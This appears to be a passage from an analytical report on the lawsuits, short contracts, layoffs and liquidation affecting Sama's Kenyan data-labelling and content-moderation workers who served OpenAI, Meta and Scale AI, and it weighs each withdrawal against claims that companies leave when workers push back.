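The moderators are not suing OpenAI, so these cases will not directly test its claim that Sama was responsible for the labellers' mental health. One episode suggests that OpenAI's instructions mattered too. In February 2022 Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. Sama told Perrigo that OpenAI added instructions covering illegal categories after the work had started. OpenAI said it never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Even on OpenAI's account, its miscommunication with Sama affected what the workers had to look for.

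### Where the cases stood in late 2026

In March 2026 Nothias wrote that both workers' cases were ongoing and could proceed to trial. That November, Nabiswa reported in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers were still seeking accountability. By then Sama was liquidating, so if the courts decide that it alone was the employer, the moderators could win and still collect very little.

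Meta has used the jurisdiction defence in a separate case over hate speech in Ethiopia. The High Court rejected it in April 2025 because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi, run by Sama, when the case began. Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for a dispute over new evidence.

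Another 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama in 2026. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that they are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. Odongo reports that almost 190 moderators are seeking the same sum, so it is unclear how many people would share it. The 30 allege, as Berhane Gebrekidan had on 60 Minutes, that people who spoke out or challenged management lost their jobs. Staff received an internal email with instructions not to comment to journalists and to report any inquiry to their manager. Many companies have a similar rule, so the email is weak evidence of retaliation. Sama did not answer Odongo's questions about the allegations.

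In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, published a statement called *How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour*. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the organisation wants compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. "Unlawful" is the organisation's judgement, since the Kenyan courts had not ruled on liability in the moderators' cases.

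### The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill

Kenya's parliament may make it harder to hold companies such as Meta responsible. Critics say the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024 would give technology companies immunity, while TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents it as a way to hold outsourcing firms accountable to their workers, and both are partly right.

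*The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Parliament of Kenya, 2024) would make an outsourcing firm responsible for any claim that an employee raises about their contract. The firm could not defend itself by saying that another company benefited from the work. The bill would therefore confirm the liability of firms like Sama, while their clients might escape liability.

Tech workers have challenged the bill in court. According to Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law*, they say it puts liability solely on the outsourcing firm, even where the technology company provides the tools and manages the work. The wording doesn't go quite that far, because no clause expressly bars a claim against a client. But the bill defines an employer as whoever enters into the contract of service, which would normally be the outsourcing firm. It also makes that firm responsible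 for providing workers' tools, even when another company owns them. This could weaken the argument that Meta was the true employer because the moderators used its software.

The bill's definition of an employee includes people who work remotely for outsourcing firms, which resembles Wako-Ojiwa's proposal to recognise digital work as employment. It is less clear whether someone with a Remotasks account would qualify.

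According to Kenyans.co.ke, the bill's sponsor, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, said that it would attract investors while respecting Kenya's labour laws, and that the trade ministry had collected the proposals from industry. In their petition, the workers blame the bill on lobbying by technology companies and their outsourcing partners, Nderi (2025) reports in *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*. Cheruiyot introduced the bill two months after Meta lost in the Court of Appeal, which is consistent with the workers' claim but doesn't prove it.

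The bill reached its third reading in the Senate on 7 August 2025. It had not become law by November 2026, according to the page *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* on Mzalendo, a site that tracks Kenyan legislation. If it passes, workers may have nobody else to claim from when an outsourcing firm runs out of money.

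## Short contracts and company withdrawals

Wako-Ojiwa told 60 Minutes that contracts in Kenya's data industry can last only days, and that companies leave when workers push for protection. None of the four firms answered either point on air, so this section relies on evidence of how Sama employed people and how each company ended its work in Kenya.

### Fixed-term contracts and benching

Sama hired its data workers on fixed-term contracts. In 2023 it acknowledged that short rolling contracts left workers insecure. It promised Fairwork to make one-year contracts the default, or to match contracts to the length of client projects where possible. Two years later, Fairwork found that Sama had matched contracts to projects but had not made one year the default. Fairwork counts the one-year default as an unkept commitment, though Sama could argue that its promise allowed either.

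Matching contract length to project length spares people on long projects repeated renewals, but it also makes a worker's job depend on the client's plans. Some contracts were still short. A woman whom Fairwork calls Faith had worked at Sama since 2023, and her contract came up for renewal every six months.

As of October 2025, Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, however long they had worked there. Between contracts it could "bench" people, leaving them to wait for a possible renewal without wages or benefits. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* adds that benched workers in the industry have to stay on call, so they can't easily take another job. One Sama worker described the bench to Fairwork as "a sort of workplace purgatory". Others said fear of it made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. Sama has promised to keep workers' grievances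 out of its renewal decisions, but it was too early for Fairwork to judge whether this worked.

Fixed-term contracts also make it cheaper to let workers go. Under Section 40 of the Employment Act, an employer that makes someone redundant owes them a month's notice or a month's pay instead, plus severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Sama paid no severance when it let a fixed-term contract run out. A man whom Fairwork calls David had been on a series of contracts since 2021. After four years, he would have been entitled to at least 60 days' severance pay if he was made redundant, but to none if his contract was not renewed.

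Wako-Ojiwa's remark about contracts of "some days" has some basis at Sama too. New workers started on training contracts of up to ten days. Sama also used casual contracts without the paid leave and private health insurance that fixed-term staff got. But a short training contract that leads to a longer one is much less objectionable than hiring people for a few days at a time.

### Sama drops OpenAI, 2022

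Sama ended its contract with OpenAI in February 2022 after the dispute over violent and sexual images, according to BigDATAwire. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, Sama said that when its East Africa team raised concerns, it immediately stopped the image project and gave notice that it would cancel all its other work for OpenAI. It said the employees who dealt with OpenAI had not vetted the request properly. Sama dismissed some people over this and changed its vetting rules.

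The image job was tiny, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for it. Sama's explanation accounts for why it dropped the images, but not so well for why it dropped the text labelling, which had included descriptions of sexual abuse from the start. Perhaps Sama no longer trusted OpenAI, or the images led Sama's executives to examine the text more closely.

Sama delivered the last batch of labelled text in March, eight months before the contract was due to end. Labellers who didn't move to other projects lost their jobs, according to the TIME investigation quoted in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. One worker recalled telling Sama that the project was "a way to provide for our families". Eight more months of the $70 monthly bonus would have come to $560, more than three times an agent's basic monthly salary. It is unclear how much notice the workers had, or whether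 those who lost their jobs got severance.

### Sama leaves content moderation, 2023

On 10 January 2023 Sama told its staff that it would stop moderating content in March. In a statement to TIME, it said that the economic climate required "more efficient and streamlined business operations" and that it would concentrate on computer vision, which means labelling images and video so that software can recognise what they show. It also gave up natural language processing, the field of OpenAI's text project.

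Hypertext (2023) reported that Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, promised severance packages to everyone affected and 12 months of "well-being support" to the moderators. That August she told the BBC that she would not have taken on the moderation work if she had known how much energy it would take away from Sama's main business. This fits the explanation she gave in January, but the lawsuits presumably took up some of that energy.

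This withdrawal came with the most notice and support of the five, but it still went badly for many of the moderators. The Financial Times reported that Sama was cutting about 200 staff and that several would be left without work permits. Elliott (2023) reported in *Meta Is Being Sued in Kenya, Again* that 260 people had to look for new jobs.

Moderation continued in Nairobi, where the Luxembourg company Majorel took over the contract. A Sama moderator whom Elliott calls David hoped to do the same job for Majorel but never heard back, and neither did any of his colleagues who applied. Temporary court orders in June 2023 suspended the dismissals and barred Majorel from blacklisting the moderators, according to TRT Afrika's *Facebook parent Meta agrees to settle dispute with content moderators* (2023), though the court had not decided whether there was a blacklist. Still, if Meta needed moderators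 in Nairobi, it is odd that Majorel didn't want any of the couple of hundred experienced ones who were out of work.

### Remotasks closes in Kenya, 2024

Scale AI closed Remotasks in Kenya in March 2024, as workers were starting to complain publicly. CBS News called the closure abrupt. In its statements to 60 Minutes and AFP, Scale AI addressed whether it had paid people but did not explain why it closed the platform. There is no sign that it offered the workers notice or support.

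Scale AI probably had no legal duty to Remotasks workers under Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, because the section protects only employees. Sama's moderators could ask a court to suspend their dismissals, but the Remotasks workers had no dismissal to challenge. They had also lost access to the accounts that presumably showed what they were owed.

### Meta drops Sama, 2026

By 2026 Sama's workers in Nairobi were reviewing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant. In late February the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with Kenyan journalists, reported that the footage included private moments. Workers said they had seen bank cards, nudity, sex and people using the bathroom, according to the AI Incident Database. Some people in the footage did not know they were being recorded, and Meta's filters sometimes left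 faces visible.

Lawsuits and regulatory inquiries followed. Meta paused its work with Sama in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), and then ended the contract. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people, about a third of its Kenyan workforce.

Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, AI Directory reports. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, called such changes standard in the industry and said that "client programs evolve". Such changes are common in outsourcing, but the end of a programme this large within two months of an international scandal was probably not a coincidence.

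Meta's explanation is hard to assess without knowing which standards it meant. If the problem was that workers saw intimate footage, Meta was at least as responsible as Sama, because the footage came from Meta's glasses and its filters had failed to hide people's faces. If Meta meant that Sama had failed to stop its workers from talking to journalists, the complaint would make more sense, but Meta would have been punishing Sama because its workers had exposed a real problem. Sama may instead have broken some other rule that neither company has made public.

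The workers had little time to prepare. *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (Kamau, 2026) reported that the layoffs would take effect at the end of April, about two weeks after the announcement. Shopifreaks says that workers got only six days' notice. Either would be less than the month's notice in Section 40, although Sama could have paid them for the remaining days. The company also promised counselling and help with the transition, according to *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya After Meta Contract Ends*, by the Kenyan technology journalist Caleb Sama (2026). In Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, the company repeated that its teams received living wages and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners.

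It is not clear how many of the 1,108 found other jobs. In the Nairobi trial, people who had left Sama still earned more than the control group, which suggests that other employers valued the experience. But Vota (2026) points out in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that those people left one at a time, and may have been the ones with the best prospects. Nobody has studied what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month. In WageIndicator's gloomier account, Edwin, a data worker who kept his job, said that ordinary companies don't value experience in tagging photos or writing prompts for chatbots.

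### Sama liquidates, 2026

In April, Sama said it would stay in business. On 9 November, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating and that the company blamed lawsuits.

Sama could have meant Motaung's case, the larger moderators' case, the one that another 30 moderators filed in 2026, or litigation over the glasses. Several years of legal fees would hurt any company of its size, and the moderators were seeking millions of dollars in compensation. But Sama had survived lawsuits since 2022, and the change in 2026 was the loss of Meta, which had been giving it work since 2017 and which WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026) describes as its biggest client. The lawsuits may have kept Sama from recovering from that loss, or Sama may have been more comfortable blaming them than its dependence on one customer. Sama's accounts would help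 to show which explanation is right.

If Sama made no further cuts after April, about 2,000 people in Kenya still worked there when it began to liquidate. It is not known whether they received notice or severance, or what will happen to Sama's remaining projects and the counselling it promised in April. Employees of an insolvent company often have to compete with other creditors for the money they are owed.

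### Do companies leave when workers push back?

Three of the five withdrawals happened before 60 Minutes aired Wako-Ojiwa's claim that companies respond to pressure by moving to a neighbouring country.

| Withdrawal | Stated reason | What had happened before | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama drops OpenAI, 2022 | Improperly vetted request for images | Sama's East Africa team raised concerns | Unknown |
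| Sama leaves moderation, 2023 | Economic climate and a narrower focus | Motaung had sued eight months earlier | Majorel, in Nairobi |
| Scale AI closes Remotasks in Kenya, 2024 | None given | Workers complained in public | Unknown |
| Meta drops Sama, 2026 | Sama did not meet Meta's standards | Workers described private footage to journalists | Unknown |
| Sama liquidates, 2026 | Lawsuits | Sama had lost Meta, and moderators were still suing | Unknown |

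Every withdrawal followed an objection of some kind, which fits her account but doesn't show that the objections caused the withdrawals. Kenyan workers had been in conflict with Sama and Meta on and off since 2019, when Motaung tried to organise a union, so almost any later withdrawal would have followed a complaint. Scale AI, for example, may have closed Remotasks in Kenya because it needed fewer people for simple tasks and more experts of the kind it recruits through Outlier.

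Sama's dismissal letter to Motaung is better evidence. According to a TIME report cited by Vota, Sama wrote that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Even so, the letter suggests that Sama thought Facebook might leave over a union, or at least wanted Motaung to think so. The liquidation also supports Wako-Ojiwa, because Sama itself gave lawsuits as the reason.

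Sama's withdrawal from OpenAI fits her claim least well. Sama's own team objected to the images, and the company agreed. Nobody was demanding new rights for workers, and Sama gave up a client but stayed in Kenya. Meta's exit in 2026 partly fits the claim. Workers spoke out and lost their jobs soon after, but the scandal was mainly about the privacy of people in the footage, and Meta might have reacted the same way if a customer had exposed it.

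The evidence that companies move to a neighbouring country is much weaker. Ruto said that Sama had planned to move to Uganda, but by October 2025 it had closed its office in Kampala, Uganda's capital. Fairwork counted about 300 Sama workers in Uganda, against more than 3,000 in Kenya. When Sama stopped moderating for Meta, the work stayed in Nairobi. Some moderation may have moved later, since the Guardian reported in April 2025 that Majorel was employing moderators for Meta in Accra, Ghana. Ghana does not border Kenya, but if Meta chose Accra to get away from the Kenyan courts, Wako-Ojiwa was still right that one country cannot protect these workers by itself.

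A company can also benefit from the possibility that it will leave, even if it stays. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that President Ruto responded to the lawsuits against Sama by promising a law to protect such companies. Workers face similar pressure on a smaller scale. Faith told Fairwork that when people raised issues, managers reminded them that many others would take the job.

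### Who pays when a company leaves

Sama can fairly say that it did what its critics wanted. Workers complained that disturbing material was making them ill, and Sama stopped taking that kind of work. If it had kept the moderation contract to save 200 jobs, more of its staff would probably have developed PTSD. It wasn't the only company to reach this conclusion. Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* notes that Cognizant, a large American outsourcing company, had already left the business.

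But most of the workers' demands were for better conditions, such as proper psychiatric care, and closing a project doesn't provide those. When Sama gave up moderation, Majorel's staff had to watch the videos instead. The change protected Sama's future employees, but the moderators who were already ill lost their wages, and some lost their right to work in Kenya.

Both can be true, because deciding to stop harmful work is separate from deciding how to stop it. Sama could have kept paying the 36 OpenAI labellers their bonus until the contract's original end date, which would have cost about $20,000, or $560 each. Meta could have fixed its filters while the glasses project was paused, or paid for several months' notice when it ended the contract. Meta could have afforded the notice, but Sama could not easily have done so after losing its biggest client.

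Contracts between clients and outsourcing firms could require this kind of payment in advance. Vota, who used to promote such outsourcing as a route out of poverty, criticises the Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm, for backing the model without accounting for the risk that a large client would leave. Ngugi reports a related complaint from the Oversight Lab that workers have to chase the contractor for compensation, although another company benefited from their work.
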